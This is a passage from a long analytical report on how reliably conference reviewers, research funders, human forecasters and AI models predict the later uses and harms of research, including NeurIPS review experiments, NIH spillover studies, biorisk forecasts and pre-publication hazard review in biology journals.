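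The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS gives a few papers a talk or a "spotlight", partly because they might interest a broad audience, so this choice is the closest thing in the experiment to a judgment about which research will spread. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they had only 3 in common.

The two committees agreed just as rarely about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with 3 in common. If every flag was justified and the committees worked independently, this overlap suggests that each caught only about 13% of the papers with ethical problems. The true share could be higher, because some flags were probably unnecessary, or lower, because both committees are more likely to notice obvious problems.

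More recent conferences seem to be about as inconsistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to simulate second committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years. Huang also checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. It gave 21.9%, but the real figure for comparable papers was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be a little low.

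### Review scores and later citations

Two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, they would always agree if they accepted the papers with the most references. So Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years and looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers of 2014. They took the logarithm of the citation counts, which stops a few famous papers from dominating the result, and compared it with the reviewers' scores:

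| Score | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Likely impact | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewers' confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in citations that a score accounts for, which is only about 6% for even the best of these scores. Among accepted papers, the quality score did not predict citations. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers' confidence was a better predictor because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier to cite.

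Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That is a reasonable reading, but the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the sample varies little. The correlation between height and success in basketball, for example, is weaker if only professionals are counted. Cortes and Lawrence could also find only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers again, so their results leave out the rest.

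Part of the explanation is that reviewers like different papers. Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the individual reviewer's general strictness and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variance was 1.28 for the shared view and 1.27 for personal opinion, so after correcting for strictness, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion.

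The question about impact was also limited to whether the work could have a major impact on "a subset of the NeurIPS community", so a reviewer who foresaw a use in biology could not record it there. The reviewer who expected the transformer to change language processing was making the kind of prediction that conferences ask for. Citation counts have a similar limitation, since a paper can collect thousands of citations without being used outside its field.

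Authors are not much better judges of their own papers. In 2021, NeurIPS authors typically gave their submissions about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

#### Papers that conferences turned down

Cortes and Lawrence report that the most cited paper NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted, but they don't name it. One well-known paper the conference rejected that year, by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, described *distillation*, in which a small neural network learns to imitate a large one. Dean has since said that the reviewers thought the paper was unlikely to have much impact. Engineers now routinely use distillation to make models inexpensive enough to run for many users or small enough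 to run on a phone.

The three authors had proposed the method for that purpose, so the reviewers missed a use that the paper itself described. A later use was harder to foresee. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models.

ICLR rejected the first paper on word2vec in 2013. Word2vec is a program that gives each word in a large body of text a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. It became one of the most widely used tools in language processing, and by 2015 researchers had also applied the technique to proteins by treating short runs of amino acids as words. The paper's lead author, Tomas Mikolov, wrote ten years after the rejection that it had shown how difficult it is to predict the impact of research.

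A method can spread even after reviewers reject the paper describing it, as these two famous papers show, but two cases are too few to tell us how often reviewers make such mistakes. Both papers were available online, and at least 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 also became public somewhere. Inconsistency among reviewers may even help unusual work, because authors can resubmit a rejected paper to a committee that may not share the first one's blind spot.

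### Three judgments about funding AI

Funders judge whole lines of research, often before there are any results. Three of their decisions about AI are old enough to check against what happened later.

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported on machine translation, which the government had funded since the 1950s. It found that human translators were cheaper and better, and that there were enough of them. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. US government funding for the subject then almost disappeared for more than a decade.

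The committee was right about the near future. A Canadian system began translating weather bulletins in 1977, but these use a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. Useful translation of ordinary text became widely available only in the 2000s. It depended on fast computers and millions of sentences that people had already translated, and more money in 1966 could not have bought either. The committee's wording was also cautious, because it allowed for a real prospect that no one could yet predict.

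In 1966, the ALPAC committee judged machine translation research by its usefulness for translation. Half a century later, researchers working on translation produced the transformer, which found uses in protein research and programming that had nothing to do with the government's need to read Russian. Nobody could have predicted those uses in 1966. The committee did leave some room for surprises by recommending that the government support the scientific study of language by computer without expecting it to help translators soon.

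The British mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI in 1973 for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research. He was an expert on fluid flow and an outsider to AI. He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two, which consisted mainly of building general-purpose robots. He thought the bridge had failed, partly because of the *combinatorial explosion*: if a program can choose among ten actions at each step, there are a hundred possible plans after two steps and a trillion after twelve. He expected automation to merge with the industries that used it and brain modelling with psychology and biology, leaving little in between.

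British funding for AI shrank to a few universities and recovered only in the 1980s. Lighthill's prediction looked right for a long time. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, and researchers on speech, vision and robots worked largely in separate fields for decades. In the long run, though, he was wrong to dismiss the link between brain research and automation, which is the point that matters most here. The most valuable ideas passed from one to the other, since neural networks began as simplified models of brain cells and are now used for practical automation.

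The third judgment was favourable. In 2004, when neural networks were still out of fashion, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a small programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, led by Hinton. Its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network, which persuaded much of the field to change its mind. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

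CIFAR picked a line of research that spread further than almost any other. But the programme, as its name suggests, was about how brains and machines perceive the world, so CIFAR's choice is not evidence that anyone expected protein models or chatbots. CIFAR also funds programmes on many other subjects, and a fair estimate of its precision would have to include those whose research did not spread.

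The two critical reports were mostly accurate about what researchers had failed to deliver, but much less useful for predicting where the research would lead. CIFAR made no detailed forecast, but did better by spending a modest amount to keep an unpopular line of research going. Three famous decisions are too few to establish a rule, and larger samples are available only for medical research.

### Base rates from medicine

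The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research, and it keeps good records of what it funds. Many of its 27 institutes and centres focus on a particular disease or part of the body. Scientists score each proposal, and an institute generally funds the best-scoring ones until its money runs out.

*Taking Stock*, Sampat's survey of research on the NIH, reports that proposals with better scores produce more publications, more patents and a greater number of highly cited publications. The scores are less informative near the funding cutoff. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) looked at funded grants that ranked within 25 places of the cutoff and found no significant link between a better rank and more papers or patents. NeurIPS reviewers were likewise better at recognizing weak papers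 than at ranking good ones.

Sampat also describes a study that compared NIH-funded researchers with similar ones funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that backs people for longer and lets them change direction. The foundation's researchers wrote more highly cited papers but also had more flops. Funding research this way would improve a funder's recall of important work but somewhat reduce its precision.

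#### How often research lands somewhere else

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a grant for one subject leads to papers on another. The NIH labels each grant with an average of about six categories, such as diseases and types of research, but it doesn't label the resulting papers. Aslan and colleagues trained a program on the grant descriptions to label the papers the same way. If a grant for diabetes and obesity led to a paper about diabetes, obesity and sleep, "sleep" would count as unexpected.

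They applied this to more than 90,000 grants and 1.2 million pairs of a grant and a paper. Some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so they also merged similar ones into 32 groups:

| | All categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after allowing for labelling errors | 66% | 55% |
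| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

To check the program, two experts labelled a small sample by hand using a different list of diseases. They found an unexpected disease in 18 of the 19 cases where the program had found one. The results also barely changed when Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited papers.

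In the old argument about planning research, Polanyi's supporters can cite the table's 70% figure, and people who want to direct research towards a disease can cite the 87% of papers that had at least one category the funder expected from the grant.

Azoulay and colleagues linked each NIH grant to the papers it supported, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. They assigned each patent to the NIH institute that had funded most of the research behind it. They conclude that "fully half" of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for a disease other than the one funded.

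Whether a proposal falls just above or just below the funding cutoff is close to chance, so some areas of research get extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise. The researchers used this to estimate what the money itself had caused. By this method, an extra $10 million produced 1.4 patents for the same disease and 2.2 for others, which would put the share for other diseases at about 61%. A simpler statistical comparison gave 2.7 and 2.3, or about 46%. Both sets of estimates have wide margins of error, so "about half" is as precise as the evidence allows.

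Most of these patents never led to treatments. Even after twenty years, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug.

#### Drugs that began as something else

Estimates of how many drugs started out with another purpose vary widely. Science Museum of Virginia's *Question Your World* mentions a study of 26 "transformative" drugs, more than a third of which were first intended for something else. The journalist Alex Philippidis reports that a team in New Zealand traced only 84 of 1,437 marketed drugs, or 5.8%, to serendipity. Philippidis gives the example of Dramamine, which was sold as an antihistamine before it became a remedy for travel sickness.

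The economist Bhaven Sampat, who also worked on the patent and grant studies, got different figures again in an earlier paper. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend each other's work, nearly 50% of the drugs in that study drew on a grant for a different disease. The share was 23% among drugs that NIH researchers had patented and that came from a disease-focused grant.

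A round figure of 40% would fall within this range, but it means little without a definition of what it counts. A drug can draw on research into another disease even if its inventors always meant it for the disease it treats. "Transformative" drugs are also a sample of famous successes. The 5.8% comes from a much larger group but counts only drugs known to have been discovered by accident, and many accidental discoveries have probably gone unrecorded.

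Companies also look for second uses of drugs on purpose. They have specialists and a financial reason to guess well, but they succeeded half as often when they tried a drug in a different area of medicine. Cambridge Judge Business School's *limits of drug repurposing* covers drugs that US regulators had already approved. Companies tried 31% of them on another disease in the same area, such as a second kind of cancer, and 67% of those attempts succeeded. They tried 18% in a different area, and 33% of those attempts succeeded.

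#### Unexpected by whom?

The use of research in a new category needn't have surprised anyone. Sampat has argued for years that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact", and warned that research can spill over from one disease to another without this being an accident. Some institutes pay for basic research that isn't aimed at a particular disease, and others cover several diseases. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer institute funding a study of how cells divide in frog embryos. The results might help people who study ageing or the regrowth of tissue, and a biologist could have predicted that at the start.

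The Jotwell review adds that scientists may describe a project as cancer research because the cancer institute has money, and then publish the results they wanted all along. A paper the author had planned would then look unexpected to the funder. Aslan and colleagues accept the general point and suggest interviewing researchers about what they had expected. Ferreira's citation measure had the same weakness.

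This may help to explain a result about targeted calls, in which the NIH asks for proposals on a narrow topic instead of waiting for scientists to suggest their own. Papers from these calls were about 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, although one would expect them to produce fewer surprises. Aslan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't settle on a cause.

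The type of grant explains some of the difference. Targeted calls often fund large collaborations, which tend to produce more varied papers, and the difference fell to about 3 points when Aslan and colleagues controlled for the major types of grant. Scientists may also tailor their proposals to a narrow call and later return to their own interests. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the view that targeting research prevents it from spreading.

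### How far the medical figures apply to AI

Unlike the AI examples, the medical studies cover a large sample that includes ordinary work. But their numbers can't simply be applied to AI, because none of the studies measured anything like the leap from translation to proteins. Moving from cancer to ageing is a step within medicine, closer to moving from translation to speech recognition, which "Attention Is All You Need" predicted.

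AI methods probably spread more easily than medical findings. A programmer can download a method and try it on new data the same day, while a drug company needs years of trials before it can sell an old drug for a new disease. AI papers also often describe general methods without naming an application, so a count of "unexpected" uses would be high even if everyone involved had expected the method to spread. Companies do much of the leading AI research with their own money, and there is no public list of what they hoped to get from it.

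None of these studies looked for harm, either. A patent for a different disease usually reflects a beneficial use, and misuse such as fraud doesn't get patented. The record in medicine is fairly reassuring for funders, because research often proves useful somewhere even if they guessed the wrong place. It doesn't offer hazard reviewers the same reassurance, because a method that is regularly used outside its original category may also be used outside the category they checked.

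Someone could repeat Aslan's study for AI. The US National Science Foundation publishes descriptions of the AI projects it funds, and a program could compare the subjects of those projects with the subjects of the resulting papers and the later papers that cited them. Asking the researchers at the start which other fields might use their work would fill the gap Sampat identified, by separating uses that nobody expected from uses that someone expected but didn't write down.

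## How well forecasters and AI models predict research outcomes

Authors, reviewers and funders have other work to do, and few of them ever learn how their predictions turned out. Specialist forecasters answer questions that are later scored, and researchers have also begun training AI models to forecast. Both might do better than conference reviewers. But most of their questions so far have been about how capable AI will become or which research will succeed, and hardly any have been about what people will use a method for.

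### When AI will reach a milestone

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers, who had recently published in leading AI venues, gave at least even odds that AI could do 33 of them within ten years. But their combined forecast was that AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem without human help, or routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, which puts the mathematics in the 2040s or later. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow reported.

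The forecast dates are the years in which the respondents' combined probability reached 50%. Many respondents gave AI some chance of getting there sooner, so one early result doesn't show that they were all wrong. The answers themselves are better evidence of unreliability. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every job only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so it is hard to see what would take the extra 69 years. The wording of the question also mattered. People asked to name the year by which machines had a 50% chance of beating humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

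Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, worried 73%. Neither fraud nor sexual imagery was on the list, although both were already common uses of AI. The researchers chose the scenarios, so these omissions reflect their views more than the respondents'. No one can score the answers as predictions, because a person may worry about something that is very likely, or about something unlikely that would be terrible.

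*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of them in a tournament with subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on three tests (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts).

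Predictions of misuse, by contrast, have tended to be too early. Several of the attacks that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018 happened only after the five-year period they had set. This makes some sense, because a model can pass a test as soon as it is good enough, while misuse also requires someone who wants to misuse the model, knows about it and can get it to work.

### Biological risk, on a test and in a laboratory

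Two studies of biology show the difference between passing a test and being useful. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

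In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

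The two percentages imply a forecast of their own. For any one person, the overall risk can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from the cases where AI passes the test:

0.3% ≥ P(AI passes) × 1.5%

So someone who held both views could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing by early 2026. On learning that AI had passed, that person should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. The two views are group medians, and perhaps no single expert held both, but the 20% limit fits the group's stated expectation that AI would take until the 2030s to pass.

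That doesn't seem to have happened. After August 2025 the institute asked another 77 people, including superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, about a very similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%. They were mostly giving their own views, not the earlier group's, and some may not have heard about o3. But passing the test may also have seemed less alarming once it had happened. A conditional forecast ("if AI can do this, the risk is five times higher") is useful as a warning only if people still believe it when the condition comes true.

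The experts also expected precautions to lower the risk substantially. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also stopped people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. We can't soon check any of these figures against experience, because such an epidemic would happen about once in 330 years at a risk of 0.3% a year, and about once in 67 years at 1.5%. People's estimates of small risks are also easily swayed. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

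#### The trial with novices

The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to test whether AI can help untrained people do laboratory work (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Everyone had eight weeks, the necessary materials, minimal instructions and internet access. Half could also use mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed three basic tasks, such as keeping human cells alive over several generations.

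Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had collected predictions from those 77 people before the results came in:

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
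| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The language models made no significant difference. Each group had about 76 people, and roughly five succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, perhaps even a doubling of the success rate. But it was large enough to test the median forecast of 27%, which would have meant about 21 successes in the group with language models.

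Forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. These results are compatible because the test consists of problems that experts have already put into words, while a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand. A hazard reviewer who looked only at the test score would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models could help an untrained person.

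The virologists did worst even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The superforecasters came closest here, but they had done worst at predicting AI's test scores in the 2022 tournament. A habit of expecting less change than other people would explain both results, since such forecasts are more accurate the less things change.

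When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They now expected only 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since models have improved a great deal since mid-2025 and forecasters have underestimated such progress before. These forecasters would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without.

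### Predicting which ideas will meet

A program can make millions of predictions, far more than the few dozen a person can make. *Science4Cast*, a benchmark from 2023, uses this capacity to test predictions of which AI concepts researchers will next study together. It represents more than 64,000 concepts, extracted from about 143,000 papers, as a network in which a line joins two concepts if they have appeared in the same paper. A program receives the network as it stood in some past year and estimates which unjoined pairs would be joined a few years later.

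The programs look for patterns that often come before a new link, such as two concepts sharing many neighbours or one of them gaining links quickly. Of the ten methods tested on the benchmark, those that relied on carefully chosen measurements of the network did better than those that learned everything from the data.

The usual score for this task is the chance that a program ranks a pair of concepts that was later joined above a pair that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But a program can score well even when most of the pairs it flags are wrong, because 64,000 concepts make about two billion pairs and few of them are ever joined. If 1,000 out of a million unjoined pairs will later be joined, a program that flags 90% of those and only 5% of the rest will flag 900 pairs correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so less than 2% of the pairs it flags will be correct.

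A link also gives little information about how a concept will be used. In 2017 a good program might have predicted that "attention" and "protein" would soon appear together, which is more than any reviewer wrote, but it couldn't have shown a biologist what to do with the transformer. A program also can't link a concept to anything until that concept is in the network, so the hardest case is a new method, which is what a reviewer has to judge.

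In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and set seven prediction tasks. In the most relevant task, a program receives a new paper and ranks all earlier papers by how often it predicts later work will build on both. For example, if future researchers combine a new method for compressing models with an old one for recognizing speech, the speech paper should rank near the top.

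The best system, an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own ranking methods, scored 0.19 on R-precision. This means that if later researchers combined the new paper with ten earlier ones, about two of those ten would be in the agent's top ten. A simple method, which looked for papers similar to the ones the new paper relied on, scored 0.16. So most of what these systems can predict seems to come from researchers usually combining work that is already closely related. The authors' predictions follow the same pattern, and a cross-domain use is an exception to it.

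#### Citations

Programs seem to predict citations better than reviewers do. The same agent's predictions of how often a paper would be cited in its first year had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual count, on a logarithmic scale. That correlation corresponds to 32% of the variation, compared with about 6% for the best of the NeurIPS reviewers' scores. However, the comparison overstates the agent's advantage. The agent worked on a much wider range of papers, while the best reviewer figure covers only accepted papers. It also looked one year ahead instead of seven, and it could use the authors' earlier citation counts, which helps because famous authors attract citations whatever they write.

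Ajith and colleagues also used their programs to simulate a year of AI research, adding each invented paper to the literature for the next ones. The invented papers were less varied than the real ones, and they grew more and more alike. If unforeseen uses come from unusual combinations, this kind of simulation would tend to miss those uses.

### Asking language models

A language model can reason about a description of a method, so it might notice a use that doesn't show up in a citation network. Language models have done best at choosing between two ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and two methods for reaching it, and asked which method had performed better when researchers tried them.

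OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on this task. After it was trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and given a program to find related papers, it scored 77% on 1,585 newer pairs. The researchers also compared the trained model with 25 specialists in language processing on 45 difficult pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority choice was right for 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the model. The model also had to give the same answer when the two ideas were swapped, which the specialists did not have to do.

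The difference is 29 right answers against 22 on 45 pairs, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The model's score of 63.6% on unpublished ideas is perhaps more impressive, because those ideas can't have been in its training data. Wen and colleagues also tried adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which didn't make the model more likely to pick them.

A small model can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained one that chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. But both the training and test sets included ideas from each period, so the small model had learned from work of the same age as its test questions. The main result is therefore weaker evidence that the model can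 predict future outcomes, although they report that the skill carried over to a separate set of recent work outside language processing.

Models trained on past results seem to beat specialists at a task that funders and laboratories care about. But the task is narrow, because someone has already chosen the goal and the model only has to predict which method will reach it better.

#### Whether, how and when

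Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked broader questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. For each advance, a model may be asked whether it will happen, which approach will achieve it, how the model would do the work itself, and when the result will appear. The main scores are for advances that came after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends.

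OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right approach out of four 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, no better than chance. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, though that comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers corrected the models' scores for a tendency to favour one answer. GPT-5.4's own research plans sounded feasible but averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what scientists did.

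For example, a paper published in December 2025 showed that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 rated it unlikely that anyone would show this by then, but rated a subtly altered, false version of the claim more likely than not. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029.

When asked whether advances would happen, GPT-5.4 did barely any better on those from before its cutoff, which it could have read about during training, than on later ones. So the questions seem to be hard for some reason besides the difficulty of predicting the future. Many of the false claims are slight alterations of true ones, and telling them apart may depend on details that no sensible forecaster would try to predict. A hazard reviewer rarely needs that much detail. It would be enough to know that somebody will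 probably find a way to do this kind of thing.

The high score for choosing an approach has the opposite problem. It is given in the question that scientists will reach the goal, and the right approach is one of the four options. A reviewer doesn't know whether the goal will be reached and has no list that is sure to include the right approach.

On a similar set of questions, people given background material on 100 advances in AI were right 73.0% of the time about whether something would happen. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 52.5% of the time with the same material. Wu and colleagues asked people to skip any events they recognized, but recruited them after many of the events had happened, so hindsight may have influenced some answers. Their study didn't compare people with GPT-5.4. Stronger models have come out since, so GPT-5.4's scores from early 2026 don't show the limit of what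 AI can forecast.

Like human forecasters, the models predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Each of the six predicted dates that were too late on average, and GPT-5.4's typical prediction was six and a half months late. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83% in May, sooner than every model that Wu and colleagues asked had predicted.

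#### What researchers will study next

The most open-ended of these tasks is to read a field's recent papers and predict what its researchers will do next. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* with IdeaForecastBench, which covers 52 machine learning topics, such as medical imaging, at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 rounds. In each round, a model proposes five ideas, and a second model checks whether papers from the next few months match them.

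The best result came from a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B, which got at least one match in 95.4% of rounds and beat the more capable GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues suspected that it scored higher because its ideas were vaguer. They had a model rate the ideas for breadth without telling it which had matched a later paper. The narrowest ideas matched 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%, and Qwen's were much broader than GPT-4.1's.

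This is the "many fields" problem from the hiss-removal example, seen here in real forecasts. Breadth may not explain the whole difference, and Li and colleagues say they can't tell how much it explains. It is also hard to decide what counts as a match. When eight people judged pairs of ideas and papers in an earlier version of the study, their agreement was only 0.135, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

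### How close this comes to predicting a use

The combination task in PRESCIENCE comes closest to predicting a cross-domain use, because it involves predicting what people will combine with a new paper. But it covers only AI papers, so it would usually miss a biologist's use of an AI method. CUSP covers biology, chemistry and medicine, but it involves predicting which method will reach a given goal, while a reviewer has the method and needs to find the goals.

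Working backwards could still be useful for predicting harms, since criminals' aims change slowly. Someone could start from a known kind of fraud and ask a model which of this month's papers would make it easier. GPT-5.4's good results on choosing an approach give some reason to try this, but they don't show that it would work. The model would have to consider far more than four options, and the right answer would usually be "none of them".

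None of these benchmarks has a task about harmful uses. The closest they come is research on *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Wen and colleagues include a question about which of two jailbreaks works better, and one of the forecasts in Li and colleagues' study correctly anticipated research on automating them. In both cases the model was predicting what researchers would do or find, not whether anyone would use the result to cause harm.

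It is also hard to test whether models can predict uses that appear years later. All current models were trained on text about Stable Diffusion, so asking one to predict the later uses of the 2015 diffusion paper would not be a fair test. Telling it to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work any better than it did with Fischhoff's students, who had the same trouble with hindsight. Researchers therefore test models on events after their training cutoff, but these tests usually look only months ahead, and diffusion models took seven years to become a serious source of misuse.

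Collecting predictions now and waiting for the outcomes would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues recommend storing forecasts about papers before those papers appear, and Wu and colleagues have begun to do this with questions about future technology. Researchers could do the same for later uses of AI research by asking people and models which other fields will take up this year's AI methods and what harm might follow, then opening the answers in 2031. The forecasts of harm would need careful handling because a public list of specific, plausible and untried misuses is an attention hazard, and publishing it would be more dangerous the better the forecasters were.

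## What hazard review before publication can catch

It can take years to learn whether a forecast of harmful use was right, but editors and companies have to decide now what to publish. A *hazard review* assesses, before publication, whether a result could enable serious harm. Some biology journals have done these reviews for more than twenty years and have hardly ever refused a paper because of one. Dangerous papers may be rare, but reviewers may also miss them or receive them too late to keep the results secret.

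### What biology journals flag and refuse

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Biologists worried much more about publishing it after the anthrax attacks of 2001, in which someone mailed deadly spores to American politicians and journalists. In the *Preamble Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), a group that included journal editors agreed that some information was too useful to terrorists to publish, but admitted that they could not yet "capture it with lists or definitions".

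The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has an unusually elaborate system, which Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Software searches every manuscript sent to its 16 journals for the names of listed germs and toxins and for other worrying phrases. People also check manuscripts against questions about misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the paper, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. By 2023 ASM had never rejected a paper or removed anything from one over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

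In an early count, ASM gave extra scrutiny to a little over 300 of about 14,000 manuscripts, or about one in 45, because they involved listed germs or toxins. It sent two of those to the full board that oversees its journals. Jan van Aken and Iris Hunger reported in a 2009 survey that the *Nature* journals had received about 74,000 biology papers over several years, flagged 28, or about one in 2,600, and refused none. ASM and the *Nature* journals were probably counting different things, since a paper can name a listed germ without seeming dangerous to an editor.

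*One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

We can't calculate the recall of these reviews because the counts leave out any dangerous papers that nobody flagged. The reviews may have had an effect even without refusals, if some authors removed details when an editor asked or decided not to submit a paper. When reviewers did recognize a serious hazard, the paper was still published.

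### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 the American Society for Microbiology's *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian researchers who wanted to control wild mice by making them infertile. They had altered mousepox, a virus that doesn't infect people, and accidentally made it deadlier, even to vaccinated mice. Readers worried that a similar change might work in related viruses that do infect people. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* names the mousepox paper as one of two that caused alarm about dual-use research after the anthrax attacks.

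The original plan was about pest control, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object to it. A search for listed germs would have missed even the finished paper. But the paper's reviewers could see the result, so they didn't have to predict it. They only had to notice that it mattered for other viruses, which is easy for a virologist.

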